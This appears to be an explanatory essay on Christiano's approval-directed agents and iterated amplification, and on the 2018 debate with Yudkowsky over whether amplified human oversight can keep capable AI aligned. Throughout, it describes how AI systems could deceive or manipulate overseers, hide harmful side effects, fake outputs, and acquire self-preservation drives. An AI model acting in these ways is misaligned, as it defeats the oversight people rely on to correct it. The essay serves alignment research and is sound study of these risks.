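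An AI that made a decision every five seconds would make 17,280 a day, while a person who spent three days on each could check about 120 a year. People could therefore review only a tiny sample, and the agent would have to predict their judgement on the rest. In a more concrete version of Christiano's proposal, the agent usually just acts, but with a small probability it submits the action to a person for a score, and it learns to choose actions that would score well if someone reviewed them. Extra time also helps only when the person could eventually follow the reasoning, and MIRI thinks transformative work needs plans that people cannot fully follow.

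Another critic worried that reliance on humans would make act-based agents slower and less creative than fully autonomous AI, and therefore likely to lose to it in the long run. Christiano replied that developers might be able to prepare the necessary human judgements in advance. Even if they couldn't, he thought it would be enough to keep the overhead of oversight under 1%. He meant the arrangement to last only until society was perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable than it was then.

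### Can a learned model of approval be trusted?

The approach relies on the AI's model of what people approve of. Christiano argued that this model could be quite rough, since even the vaguest understanding of humans is enough to guess that they would not approve of being killed. He pictured the right interpretation of human preferences as surrounded by a huge crater of interpretations that are good enough. An agent that lands anywhere in the crater will ask the user what to do and avoid manipulating them, and it can then correct its remaining errors.

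Yudkowsky disagreed. According to Christiano's account in a comment on the post, the objection was that an AI studying people might conclude that they approve of whatever maximises expected utility, under some learned notion of utility. That notion could fit the training examples well but differ slightly from what people really value. In a new situation, the action that scored highest under it might kill the users or do something else irreversible, and the AI would wrongly predict that people would approve.

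Christiano wrote that, to a human, this would be a comically bad prediction of what humans do. People have already discussed this kind of error, he argued, and they say plainly that nobody should take irreversible and possibly catastrophic actions without checking first. To avoid the error, an AI only has to infer from "I think X would be a catastrophic mistake" that the speaker won't do X. Christiano also thought utility maximisation described people so badly that a good learner would have little reason to settle on it. In his view, the AI need not get a strange case right the first time, provided it notices that it is uncertain.

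Ryan Carey replied that the crater argument seems true within the range of what humans actually do, where actions close to good ones are probably good too. But an agent that searches for the highest-scoring action may leave that range and find an extreme case that nobody foresaw, possibly with catastrophic results.

Suppose, for illustration, that one action in a million is terrible but gets a very high score from the model of approval. An agent that picks one human-like action at random has a one-in-a-million chance of choosing such an action. An agent that compares ten million actions will come across about ten of them and probably choose one, because their scores are so high. Carey mentioned an alternative to full optimisation called quantilising, which means picking at random from the best-scoring part of a known range of actions. If a quantiliser picks from the top 1%, the chance of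 disaster is at most 100 times the original risk, or one in 10,000, but it will usually pass over the very best action.

Christiano and Carey could both be right, since they are describing different mistakes. Christiano's answer works well for catastrophes that people have talked about, and today's language models can easily predict that users would object to being killed. Carey's point is about actions that score well because the model has misjudged them, and a stronger search will find more of these.

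Christiano accepted a version of this worry about human reviewers. An AI that learns from people's scores may find proposals that distort a person's judgement merely by being read. He noted that some safety researchers considered this a deal-breaker. His main safeguard was to let the reviewer, before reading a proposal, consult AI systems only slightly less powerful than the one that wrote it.

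## How amplification builds a strong overseer from weak systems, 2015 to 2018

Christiano wants human reviewers to consult AI systems almost as powerful as the one they are judging. Those helpers must also have been judged, so he proposes using earlier versions of the same AI. He sketched the idea in 2014 under the name bootstrapping, worked on its parts over the next few years, and by 2018 had turned it into a training method called iterated amplification, which many people call iterated distillation and amplification (IDA).

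In a 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Christiano illustrated the need for amplification with an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with physics that nobody can follow. If the overseers approve the design, they are trusting the AI instead of judging its plan. If they refuse everything they can't follow, they permanently give up a large range of things the AI could do. Christiano hopes amplification will produce an overseer who can follow the argument.

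### One round of the loop

The method starts with a person, H, and a weak AI, A₀. Each round has two steps:

1. Amplify: H answers questions with the help of many copies of the current AI, Aₙ.
2. Distil: developers train a new AI, Aₙ₊₁, either to match the answers of H and the helpers or to give answers that they rate highly.

Aₙ₊₁ then replaces Aₙ as the helper, and the next round begins. In symbols, Aₙ₊₁ = Distil(Amplify(H, Aₙ)). H stays the same throughout.

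Amplification makes the answers better but slower. In one of Christiano's examples, H wants to know whether salt or sugar dissolves better in water, and the AI can't answer. H asks it how people measure solubility, then how much salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams), then how much sugar does (2 kilograms). H concludes that sugar is more than five times as soluble. Distillation restores the speed by training the next AI to answer such questions directly.

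*Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Cotra, 2018) compares the loop to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned to play Go without studying human games. Its neural network suggested promising moves, and a slow search used those suggestions to look further ahead. Training then adjusted the network to predict what the search would choose, which improved the next search.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) treats the lack of an external objective as the main difference between its method and AlphaGo Zero's. The rules of Go determine who has won, but most of the questions people care about have no equivalent test. Under the paper's method, the only standard for a good answer is how the human expert, H, chooses subquestions and combines the replies, which usually requires value judgements as well as facts.

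H's time is scarce, so Christiano and colleagues record H's decisions on a sample of questions and train a second model, H′, to predict them. They then use H′ in place of H to generate most of the training examples. H′ only has to learn how to split questions and combine answers, which they expect to take much less data than learning to answer the whole question. They have to keep collecting new decisions from H, because H sees different replies as the helpers improve.

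In their version, the AI starts out giving random answers. The human, H, ignores them and answers easy questions alone. The AI learns to copy those answers, and H can then use its help to answer slightly harder questions. Cotra's summary instead assumes that the initial AI, A₀, is already close to human level, which some readers considered misleading.

### A tree of 11,111 tasks

Suppose a question is far too big for one person to answer in a day. The person splits it into ten parts and gives each part to someone else, who also has one day. Those ten people split their parts in the same way, and so on through four levels of splitting. The number of one-day tasks is

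1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,111,

or about 30 years of work for one person who never takes a day off. Nobody would hire 11,111 people for every question, and distillation is supposed to make that unnecessary.

To keep the example simple, let A₀ be able to do one person's daily task in a single call, meaning one request and one reply. H with ten copies of A₀ then covers 11 tasks: H's own and ten others. Developers train A₁ to do in one call what that group does, so H with ten copies of A₁ covers 1 + 10 × 11 = 111 tasks. If distillation loses nothing, the loop continues like this:

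| Helper | One call stands in for | H with ten copies covers |
|---|---|---|
| A₀ | 1 task | 11 tasks |
| A₁ | 11 tasks | 111 tasks |
| A₂ | 111 tasks | 1,111 tasks |
| A₃ | 1,111 tasks | 11,111 tasks |

H can now cover the whole tree in one day by replacing each of the ten branches below the top with a single call to A₃. One more distillation gives A₄, which answers the original question in one call. Each round makes the imagined team about ten times larger, while H still spends only a day on a question. The work per question falls from 30 years to a day, but the developers need H to work through many questions in each round of training.

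Christiano and colleagues write that the trained AI approximates "an exponentially large team of copies of H" but will generally not follow the tree's structure when it answers. The tree only produces training examples, and the AI may learn to treat the problem as a whole, which is often much more efficient than solving the pieces separately. This makes the method more practical but makes the AI's work harder to oversee. People could in principle inspect any of the 11,111 tasks in the tree, but they can't inspect the steps inside one call to A₄ in the same way.

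If the rounds went on forever and every distillation copied the group perfectly, the result would be an endless tree of people consulting people. Christiano calls it HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". Nobody could build HCH, but it is useful in theory because any task beyond it is also beyond an AI that only imitates it.

### The induction claim

The safety argument works like a proof by induction. It assumes that A₀ is aligned, that H and many copies of an aligned Aₙ form an aligned group, and that an AI trained on an aligned group is aligned. If these assumptions hold, A₁ is aligned, so A₂ is too, and so is every later AI, however capable.

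Cotra lists the two steps as conditions that the scheme probably needs but that may not be enough. Distillation also requires the overseer to be smart enough, relative to the AI in training, to notice when that AI is doing something wrong. Amplification makes the overseer smart enough. Christiano told 80,000 Hours that he hopes the overseer will always be smarter than the AI it is training, since it consists of a person and several copies of that AI, but he also said that the person's part becomes minimal by the end of training. At that point a few copies of the AI are in effect overseeing their own successor, and people's safety depends on whether alignment has lasted through all the earlier rounds.

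Christiano wants each AI to pass on what he calls corrigibility, which roughly means trying to help the user and keep the user in control. He doesn't expect it to pass on a full account of human values. He hopes that an AI can learn corrigibility more easily than values, and that small errors in learning it will do less damage.

In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018), Stuart Armstrong objects that an AI is aligned only for certain tasks and at certain levels of power. A spam filter, for example, is aligned as long as it can't influence who sends or receives messages. Armstrong accepts that developers could probably find a process that keeps Aₙ₊₁ safe when it has the same tasks and options as Aₙ. But the loop is meant to give Aₙ₊₁ bigger tasks and more options, and he thinks its safety with those is much harder to show.

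A reader replied that Cotra's summary, Armstrong's main source, leaves out corrigibility. An AI that wants to keep its user in control doesn't need to know the right answer in every new situation, because it can ask. Armstrong was doubtful because he had repeatedly tried and failed to make a strong form of corrigibility work. The reply narrows the gap he found, because "keep the user in control" changes less from task to task than "do what is best". But someone still has to show that the AI will understand and want this at each new level of ability, and induction can't show that.

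### Matching the group or pleasing it

Developers can train Aₙ₊₁ either to imitate the group or to win its approval, and the two versions have different risks. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, then at MIRI, 2020) calls them imitative amplification and approval-based amplification.

In imitative amplification, the AI scores well when its answer is close to the group's. Perfect training leads to HCH, which consists entirely of people, so the developers can try to make it safe by choosing and instructing those people well. Training doesn't reward the AI for giving an answer that none of them would have given.

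In approval-based amplification, the group rates the AI's answers and training increases the ratings. This produces a tree in which people alternate with models, and each model is trained to win the approval of a person who is consulting an earlier model. Hubinger thinks this tree could be more capable than HCH, because people can often recognise a good idea that they would never have had themselves. It could also be less capable, if the models produce convincing but empty ideas. The models have a direct incentive to fool H, and Hubinger considers it quite difficult to guarantee that the tree is safe.

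Christiano has said he prefers approval for the distillation step. His reply to the original dilemma therefore contains a smaller version of it, since imitation is easier to trust but approval may be needed to make the AI capable. In one compromise, H and the helpers work out their own answer before seeing the AI's, then rate the AI on how close it came. Hubinger notes that this leads back to HCH, so it loses the extra ideas approval could offer as well as the added risk.

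*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), from DeepMind, proposes a related method in which people judge outcomes. The method trains a model to predict a user's judgments and uses its predictions as an agent's reward. When outcomes are too complicated for the user to judge, agents from the previous round help. For example, a user who wants to train an agent to write fantasy novels would have to read every draft. Simpler agents could help the user judge a novel by summarising the plot, checking the grammar and describing how the characters develop.

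Leike and colleagues call this recursive reward modelling and regard it as a form of iterated amplification. They warn that the helpers must check every aspect of the result, because the new agent may do anything with an aspect that nobody checks. They also say their induction argument holds only if developers can limit how errors build up from one agent to the next.

### Two growth curves

The tree shows that the amount of work can grow very quickly, but 30 years of work by ordinary people may still not produce a plan that one exceptional mind could find. On the invented scale used earlier, the overseer starts at level 100 and the task needs level 150. Two possible growth curves look like this:

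| Round | Each round adds 10% | Each gain is half the last |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115 |
| 3 | 133 | 117.5 |
| 4 | 146 | 118.8 |
| 5 | 161 | 119.4 |

With 10% growth per round, the overseer passes 150 in the fifth round, but it stays below 120 if its gains halve each round. The two curves are identical after one round, so an early success gives little evidence about which is right.

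Amplification can succeed even if its gains shrink. If the first gain is 10 and each later gain is a fraction *r* of the one before, the overseer's level approaches 100 + 10/(1 − *r*), which is above 150 whenever *r* is greater than 0.8. With *r* = 0.9, the overseer passes 150 in the seventh round. However, the AI trained by distillation may be somewhat worse than the group it learned from. If amplification adds 10% and distillation then loses one eleventh of the total, the next AI is back at 100.

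The optimistic curve depends on Cotra's explicit assumption that there is some threshold of general ability, and that anyone above it could eventually solve any problem that any intelligence could, given enough time, memory and equally capable assistants. At least some people have to be above the threshold. If they are, the tree's ability is limited only by the resources available to it.

Christiano gave one of the best examples on the other side. In 2016 he imagined people who have never learned calculus, each working for a single day, who must together write a very good textbook on general relativity. A day might be too short for anyone to understand the theory, in which case the understanding would have to be spread across many people who still manage to write sentences that explain it. He said that this sounded like a hard problem. Adding another level to the tree brings in more people,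 each still limited to one day.

Sudden insight may be another obstacle. People often think about a problem for months and then solve it without knowing how, so they can't easily break the process into subquestions. Hubinger says imitative amplification would fall short if hard problems need such insights and trees of people can't reproduce them.

The disagreement continues in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, where Steven Byrnes (2026) says he thinks AI systems made this way would be too weak to play an important part in causing or preventing a catastrophe from superintelligence. He would like to keep the idea of approval-directed agents and drop amplification. But he admits that this brings back the limit on the overseer's competence, because an overseer who has never heard of the physics behind some new nanotechnology can't judge a plan to explore it, and neither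 can an AI's learned imitation of that overseer.

### What else the scheme needs

Even steady growth would not make the overseer safe to rely on, and Christiano worked on several other problems, including one he calls informed oversight. The overseer has to know what the agent knows, and being smarter than the agent doesn't guarantee this. Suppose an agent recommends a supplier because it noticed that the supplier's safety records are easy to forge. A very intelligent overseer who sees only a good price and tidy records may approve. Amplification gives the overseer more thinking power, but developers also need a way to get the relevant facts out of the agent.

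Large trees are less reliable because rare mistakes have more chances to happen. If each task has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going badly wrong, a tree of 11,111 tasks has about a 67% chance of at least one such failure. Giving every task to three workers and taking the majority answer can reduce this risk. If the workers' failures are independent, at least two of the three fail on about 3 in 100 million tasks, and the risk for the whole tree falls to about 1 in 3,000. This takes three times as much work, and because copies of the same AI tend to make the same mistakes, the real improvement could be much smaller.

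Security concerns inputs that mislead the overseer, such as a document written to manipulate whoever reads it. Christiano's approach, security amplification, is to build a group that is harder to attack than its members. One way is to show each member only a small piece of the input, too small to contain a persuasive message. In a comment on Christiano's 2018 post *Prize for probable problems*, Eric Langlois argued that the group as a whole could remain vulnerable. A group flexible enough to be useful can probably carry out any computation, so the right input might make it run an attacker's program even though no member saw anything suspicious. William Saunders added that members who see only small pieces may find it harder to notice an attack. Christiano had already lowered his goals for security amplification because of an earlier criticism, though he believed the scheme survived in a slightly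 different form.

Finally, developers need to limit what the trained AI does in the worst case. An AI can match the group on every training question and still do something disastrous in a rare situation. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* records that he is optimistic about three approaches to this problem: verification (proving that a network has some property), interpretability (working out what is happening inside it), and adversarial training (searching for inputs that make it misbehave and training it not to).

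Hubinger describes two ways to build such checks into the loop. In the first, H and the helpers inspect the new AI from time to time for signs of deception, but an AI that is already deceptive may be good at hiding it. In the second, they inspect it throughout training and reward it for passing. This could steer the AI away from deception before it starts, but the AI might learn to pass the inspection without being safe.

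### How Christiano thought it might fail

In *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. He listed the obstacles that he thought might be fatal:

- Some important kinds of thinking may be too big for an AI to learn safely from a person and impossible to split up safely. Security amplification may also be impossible.
- Amplification may run into the same basic problems that MIRI was studying, and so may work only once people understand thinking much better.
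- The loop may magnify some kinds of error or harmful optimisation that developers can't easily control.
- Corrigibility may make no sense on closer inspection, may be too hard to learn, may give less protection than he hoped, or may not survive amplification.
- It may be impossible to guarantee safe behaviour in the worst case.
- Informed oversight may be impossible even if amplification works well, especially when the overseer has to decide which behaviour would be catastrophic.

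Christiano awarded half the money to Wei Dai for a post and discussion about how hard it is to learn corrigibility in small pieces. Langlois received $3,000 for his point about security. The remaining $2,000 went to Saunders for explaining a design constraint that Christiano thought would make people less optimistic about the scheme.

Christiano insisted that the resulting AI be competitive with unsafe AI, which made the task harder. His long-term goal was to meet this standard for every powerful AI technique. At the time he was trying to match only reinforcement learning, including systems like AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero. He thought reinforcement learning was the most likely route to powerful AI in the short term and was especially hard to make safe. Cotra considers it reasonable to expect the finished AI to cost about as much to run as any other, because it is another trained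 network. She leaves open whether the training would be affordable.

Christiano thinks AI alignment is a problem almost entirely because of competition. He told 80,000 Hours that if everyone's property were perfectly secure, people could ignore the race, keep to their own land and resources, and develop AI as slowly and carefully as they liked.

A commenter on the prize post pointed out that the method might also have to compete with less careful versions of itself. Splitting tasks into very small pieces is supposed to protect the people in the tree, but it probably makes some tasks harder or impossible, so another developer could get a more capable AI by running the same loop with larger pieces.

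## The 2018 exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano

In March 2018, Yudkowsky wrote a quick summary of his doubts about amplification. He published it two months later as *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, with Christiano's replies inserted between the objections. Yudkowsky warned that he might have misunderstood the scheme. Overall, he complained that each time Christiano answered one objection, he seemed to make another worse, and that he couldn't see any single version of the scheme that would meet all the objections.

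Christiano replied that all the difficulties were legitimate and that he largely agreed with Yudkowsky's description of them, but he disagreed about how much they counted against amplification. He argued that most of them would also arise for other approaches, including MIRI's mathematical work on how an ideal agent should reason, so turning to that work seemed to him to postpone the hard part.

### The Chinese Room Bureaucracy

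Yudkowsky had once asked what a large group of small, aligned agents would look like before training compressed it into a single AI. Christiano described people who each live for one day and pass around the phone numbers of other agents, though none of them understands the whole. Yudkowsky called this a Chinese Room Bureaucracy, after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment in which a man in a room, who speaks only English, produces fluent answers in Chinese by following written rules for handling Chinese characters.

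Yudkowsky thinks the room in Searle's Chinese room argument can understand things that the man inside it can't. Searle had concluded that the room does not understand Chinese, because the man does not. If the room orders dinner in Chinese, the man has no way to make it order what he likes. Yudkowsky concludes that an agent's good intentions can guide only what the agent understands, so kind and honest people could operate a machine that does terrible things. Letting them break the rules whenever they saw fit would not help, because they wouldn't know which steps mattered.

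Christiano answered that misalignment "isn't a thing that magically happens". He said he hoped to combine weak agents without adding any process that searches for harmful results.

Yudkowsky gave the example of a bureaucracy that improves its proposals by a kind of artificial evolution, keeping whichever ones win the most approval from its members. If the members have an IQ of 90 and live for a day, and the search is much smarter than they are, he would expect it to find ways of hacking them. Christiano agreed that this would put them "back to square one". Amplification works only if a group can become more capable without such a search, and he thought this depended on whether people can split hard thinking into small pieces.

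One reader pointed out that ordinary companies produce work that no employee could do alone, yet they are only moderately misaligned. The reader attributed this to executives having a fairly good idea of the whole picture, even if they rely on managers for the details. This is somewhat reassuring if every important plan has a summary that an executive can follow, but Yudkowsky had chosen a test case that he thought had no such summary.

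### Could one-day agents invent Hessian-free optimisation?

Christiano challenged Yudkowsky to name something that a group of this kind could never do. Yudkowsky imagined agents who start the day knowing only arithmetic, are bright enough to learn algebra by evening, and then disappear. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation.

This method trains a neural network using the curvature of its error, without writing out the full table of curvatures, called the Hessian. For a network with a million adjustable numbers, the table would have a trillion entries. The method uses only the table's effect in one direction at a time, which a computer can estimate by comparing the slope at two nearby points, as *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) explains. *A New Perspective on Shampoo's Preconditioner* (2024) credits Martens with introducing the method to deep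 learning in 2010.

Yudkowsky admitted that his example, Hessian-free optimisation, was slightly out of date, since he thought nobody used it any more. He chose it because it has no obvious everyday comparison. People can get some idea of a second derivative by thinking of acceleration, but he doubted that any metaphor would teach someone without calculus to use Hessian-free optimisation in a design. Even if one existed, such a person would be very unlikely to come up with it. If the group somehow succeeded, he thought, each member would be like an immortal dog trained to operate a computer, and the intelligence and aims would be in a program that none of them understood.

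Christiano replied that they could run the experiment, though not with this exact task, because inventing new algorithms was far beyond the AI of 2018. He thought people could split up tasks that seemed to him even harder, but he wanted Yudkowsky to say beforehand what would count. In the comments, he said he expected good demonstrations within a year or two. When a reader followed up two years later, Christiano said progress had been reasonable but much slower than he had hoped.

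The comments also made the disagreement more precise. A reader doubted that a group could safely work out how to copy a human brain into a computer. Christiano asked whether 100,000 scientists, each thinking for a week, one after another, could fail to match one scientist thinking for a year. The reader accepted that they probably could match the one scientist, but not if the turns were much shorter. Ten million scientists with ten minutes each have about 190 years between them, and the reader didn't think they could safely do what one scientist does in a week. A week is long enough to spend a day or two absorbing what earlier scientists found and then add to it. With ten minutes, no individual ever has the theory in their head, so it exists only in the pattern of messages. Another reader feared that on really creative problems, catching up might take the whole week.

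Christiano thought people could divide up the knowledge as well as the work. One person could handle condition A and another condition B, while a third reasons about "the theory that satisfies both". He claimed that this works for anything people can write down formally, including calculus. However, people who only manipulate symbols may test a theory without noticing that it is itself a program with its own aims. Christiano's answer was to have other members inspect it in pieces. The group then depends on dividing up thought for its safety as much as for its ability. A failure of inspection could be much harder to notice than a failure to solve a problem, because the group may go on to use the theory instead of returning no answer.

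### No referee

Christiano had offered AlphaGo as a model for amplification, but Yudkowsky objected that the rules of Go provided an outside standard for correcting that program. He described a case without such a standard, in which a network's Go moves get somewhat better the longer it runs. Someone trains a second network to jump straight to the state that the first reaches after 100 steps, then runs the first from there for another 200. If the original network stops improving at some point, the new one won't get past that point either, and the procedure includes no check on whether it is playing well. On this view, amplification can bring out only the intelligence that the starting agent would eventually have reached.

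Christiano accepted this. He wrote that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he expected even people with little time to converge on good enough answers eventually. Yudkowsky partly agreed, and believed that a civilisation of long-lived Paul Christianos "could do nice things". But Christiano's method needed so many training examples that each simulated person could work for only a day, and Yudkowsky understood that the first agents would be less intelligent than an average human. He wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 and one day to live would ever discover fire or invent the wheel.

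### X and only X

Suppose developers ask an AI for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. They can run the program on thousands of cubes, count its moves and reward the AI for good results. But the program might also use the computer's memory chips to send out mobile-phone signals. The developers want a program that only solves the cube, and they have no simple test for whether it does anything else. Yudkowsky called this the X-and-only-X problem.

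It favours careless teams, who can train for X and stop there, while a careful team has to solve new basic problems first. Yudkowsky thought these problems were solvable, but he counted them among added difficulties that together would very plausibly take an extra two years.

Christiano described the cause a little differently. Training rewards only X, but it may produce an agent that wants Y, and the agent's actions then serve both. His remedy had two parts:

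- An overseer smarter than the agent learns to recognise actions that aim at a harmful side effect. Developers give the overseer insight into the agent's thinking, for instance by having the agent share part of its network with a model that explains it.
- Developers use adversarial training, verification or interpretability to keep the agent from behaving badly in rare situations.

Christiano considered both parts hard, and both depended on amplification to supply the smarter overseer. He wrote that he would be largely convinced his approach was doomed if Yudkowsky could convince him that either part was impossible.

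The first part runs into the problem of informed oversight, since a smarter overseer may still not know what the agent knows. Arbital's *Informed oversight* says that the overseer's rating of an output must be as good an estimate of the output's true value as any the agent could make. If it is, the agent gains nothing by aiming at the rating instead of the real task. But an AI that hid a phone signal in a program would know where it was, while the overseer would have to search the whole program. Much of Christiano's reply therefore depends on the insight into the agent's thinking, which nobody yet knew how to provide.

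A reader suggested choosing a better X, such as "be a competent, correctable assistant that avoids catastrophes". People obviously wouldn't approve of hidden phone signals, so an agent with this property would try hard not to produce them. The reader acknowledged that most of the difficulty lies in giving an agent exactly this property instead of something close to it, and that even such an assistant might manipulate people by accident.

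### The imitation dilemma

The idea in Christiano's work that most interested Yudkowsky was exact imitation of a person, which he saw as one way to avoid the problem altogether. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the original, and its programs would contain hidden functions only if that person's would. The same is not true of an AI that learns to win the person's approval. Yudkowsky said he would be more or less content to give Christiano, or the researcher Carl Shulman, "the keys to the universe" and expect to get them back.

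But imitating someone is often harder than outperforming them. Yudkowsky's example was Shusaku, a nineteenth-century Japanese Go master. Building a program that beats Shusaku is easier than building one whose games a scholar couldn't tell from his. People are much smarter than pocket calculators but still can't imitate one without pencil and paper. An AI that could pass for a human under any examination would need all the human's abilities on top of its own, and Yudkowsky thought it would probably be smarter than anyone on Earth.

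Developers who want exact imitation therefore need a superintelligence before they can begin, and must control it without the method that was supposed to make it safe. They may also have to wait for it while others build less powerful AIs that are already dangerous. If they settle for a rougher imitation, a weaker AI may be enough, but they lose the reason for trusting it.

Whether Yudkowsky would trust an imperfect imitation of Christiano depends on how it differs from him. He would trust an AI that behaved exactly like Christiano with five IQ points fewer, if he were certain that was the only difference. He would not trust one whose outputs were only close to Christiano's on some numerical measure, because a clever adversary can do a lot with small changes. Testing only whether an AI convinces human judges would not protect against anything humans can't detect.

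This is the safe-but-insufficient dilemma applied to copying people. That same year, Leike and colleagues wrote that a good enough imitator of aligned humans should be aligned too, but that even a perfect one would perform only as well as the humans it copies, apart from being faster and more consistent. They expected other methods to outperform imitation in the long run, though they thought imitators might serve for a while as research assistants.

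Christiano agreed that exact imitation was implausible and said his approach did not depend on it. He was willing to train imitations that "mess up all over the place", provided they never search for harmful results. His aim was to arrange things "so that being a lot dumber doesn't break alignment". For example, an AI that roughly imitates an honest bookkeeper might misplace receipts and add up columns wrongly, but a group could catch many of those mistakes by having several copies do the same sum. Embezzlement would be harder to catch, because a dishonest copy would take care to hide it from the checks.

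The distinction resolves half of the dilemma, because an imitation no longer has to be close to a human in every way to be safe. It does not explain how developers will keep the harmful searches out. Christiano relied for that on the same two remedies as before, on amplification, and on every earlier round having gone well. Yudkowsky doubted that the remedies would be enough. He argued that to imitate even a person with an IQ of 90 for a day, an AI has to be able to think about systems roughly as complicated as that person, and that such an AI could do all sorts of things without its developers noticing.

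In a follow-up discussion, Yudkowsky added that training a system for some behaviour produces one that mostly shows that behaviour but goes wrong on odd inputs, and that a powerful search will find those inputs. Christiano said he needed a system that keeps a very wide margin between itself and anything irreversible, and that it didn't have to match the intended behaviour closely on every input. He hoped the margin would not make the system much harder to train.

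Yudkowsky also argued from evolution, which selected humans for reproduction without making them pursue it. In the comments on the 2018 exchange, Christiano replied that evolution involved no effort to prevent this, whereas developers can train an AI on cases where the goal they want and its rivals call for different actions, and can use an AI nearly as smart to supervise the process. He also thought developers had an easier target, closer to breeding an animal for docility than to breeding it to care about some complicated thing. He thought there was a reasonable chance that people could already breed docile superhumans by fairly basic methods. Nobody will run the experiment to test that guess, but his point about effort does weaken the comparison between evolution and AI training.

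Language models have since provided some evidence on this disagreement. After GPT-3, Christiano argued that Yudkowsky had been too pessimistic. It looked to him as though rough imitations of people would do useful work, and broadly share people's views about what one should do, well before they became dangerous. A defender of MIRI's position replied that it did not look much worse to him yet, because GPT-3 couldn't do the kind of thinking that worried him.

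Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *GPTs are predictors not imitators* and argued that the task GPTs are trained on is harder than being a human. For example, a chess columnist has the game in front of him, while a model that predicts the column word by word has to work out the moves. A critic granted that the task does not cap a model at human intelligence, but thought other parts of the reasoning were confused.

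Christiano was right that useful imitation did not require superintelligence. But it has come without the guarantee that attracted Yudkowsky, because that guarantee depended on knowing whom the AI was imitating. A language model learns to continue text by every kind of person in its training data. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that such a model can therefore be expected to absorb malicious behaviour and the drive for self-preservation, and calls making it behave well in all contexts an open problem.

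### A million predictors and 14 million days

Christiano had once outlined a plan to Yudkowsky for cases where developers can't trust the AI that imitates people. They would train a million different predictors, enough that at least one would probably have no aim except to predict people faithfully. They would then look for cases where the predictors disagreed, ask a real human, and discard the predictors that were wrong.

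Running a million predictors to get one answer takes a million times as much compute as running one. Christiano agreed that a slowdown of that size would make the plan unworkable. He said he had offered the plan only as one possible approach and had since become pessimistic about versions that compress the million predictors into a single network. He now put more hope in proving properties of networks and examining their internals.

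Yudkowsky's second complaint was about the number of human answers. Suppose the bureaucracy sends a quadrillion messages, and a dishonest predictor can corrupt the result by faking a billion of them. That is one message in a million, so the predictor takes a millionth of the probability away from the real messages and gives it to the fakes. Each time developers check a real human message, the honest predictor will have given it a probability higher by about one part in a million. After *n* checks, the odds in favour of the honest predictor are

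(1/(1 − 0.000001))ⁿ ≈ e^(n/1,000,000).

| Human samples | Odds in favour of the honest predictor |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 2.7 to 1 |
| 7 million | 1,100 to 1 |
| 14 million | 1.2 million to 1 |

Yudkowsky's figures are correct on these assumptions. He wanted the second seven million samples because, out of a million dishonest predictors, a thousand could get 1,000 to 1 ahead through lucky bets. Each sample was a person thinking for a day, so 14 million samples would take one person more than 38,000 years, or a million people two weeks each. He also suspected that developers might need 14 million samples for every predictor they wanted to remove.

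Christiano's best guess was that, under plausible assumptions, developers would need only O(1) samples per bad predictor, a number that does not grow as the fakes become rarer. He didn't explain how to achieve this, but he called it a tricky maths problem and said researchers are good at those.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) later made some progress in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, which described an imitator that deliberately underestimates the probability of every action and uses the leftover probability to ask the human. For example, it might be considering two models of a person, one that gives "yes" 50% and "no" 50%, and another that gives "yes" 30% and "no" 70%. If the imitator takes the lower figure for each answer, it says "yes" 30% of the time, says "no" 50% of the time, and asks the remaining 20% of the time. Cohen and colleagues showed that the requests for help rapidly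 become less frequent.

In Yudkowsky's example, an imitator like this would ask about one message in a million, and it would never send the fakes as long as the honest predictor was among the models it gave significant weight. It would still need millions of human answers to permanently rule out the dishonest predictor, since each answer would provide no more evidence than before, but it could work safely while collecting them. However, nobody knows a practical way to build it. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) calls this an open question. It suggests that a set of several models might be a step towards an approximation, but expresses reluctance to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the set covers all the possibilities that matter.

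Yudkowsky said he could be interested in a scheme that ran about 20 times slower than its rivals, but Christiano thought even a tenfold slowdown was "almost totally doomed". This fits Christiano's insistence on competitive AI. AI Impacts records that MIRI is more willing than he is to settle for an AI with very narrow capabilities.

### What would change Yudkowsky's mind

Yudkowsky ended with a list of conditions. He would begin to take a practical interest in amplification if he believed all of the following about imperfect imitations of people, and about imitations of whole groups made up of them:

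- Developers can get AIs powerful enough to learn these imitations before some other, unaligned AI ends the world.
- The imitations reliably stay as good as the people they copy, in spite of their imperfections.
- Enough of them together can carry out a pivotal act, and the good intentions of the members govern what the group does.
- Developers can either trust one AI to do the imitating or get a trustworthy result by combining AIs that they don't trust.

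Yudkowsky saw a problem with each half of the last condition. If developers knew how to trust an AI that powerful, they could use the same knowledge to align a powerful AI directly and skip the imitation. If they combined untrusted AIs, they would have to limit the slowdown to a factor of about 20 and use so few human samples that about 100 carefully vetted people could supply them. Even finding those 100 people seemed to him an enormous demand. The alternative was a scheme that millions of mostly unvetted people could carry out safely under a government competent and trustworthy enough to run it, and he didn't believe such governments existed.

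As things stood, Yudkowsky expected one of three outcomes for amplification. It would never start if developers waited for enough computing power and human data, it would fail if they used weak AIs, and it would kill everyone if they used a superintelligence. He did not want the argument to become political, because he thought his technical objections came first. Christiano also considered the disagreement almost entirely technical. He said that needing a million people would not rule out the scheme for him, because he had a different view of what those people would have to do.

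By then, Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed that aligned parts do not guarantee an aligned whole, that developers can't count on exact imitation, and that large sets of competing predictors would probably not work. Neither thought anyone was close to solving the alignment problem. Yudkowsky wrote that he couldn't point to any MIRI paper that would work to align a powerful AI, and that it was unusual to have an idea that directly addressed even one of the difficulties. He thought trustworthy imitation might prove vital, and he recommended giving Christiano as much money as Christiano said he could use.

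## Experiments on splitting hard problems into small steps

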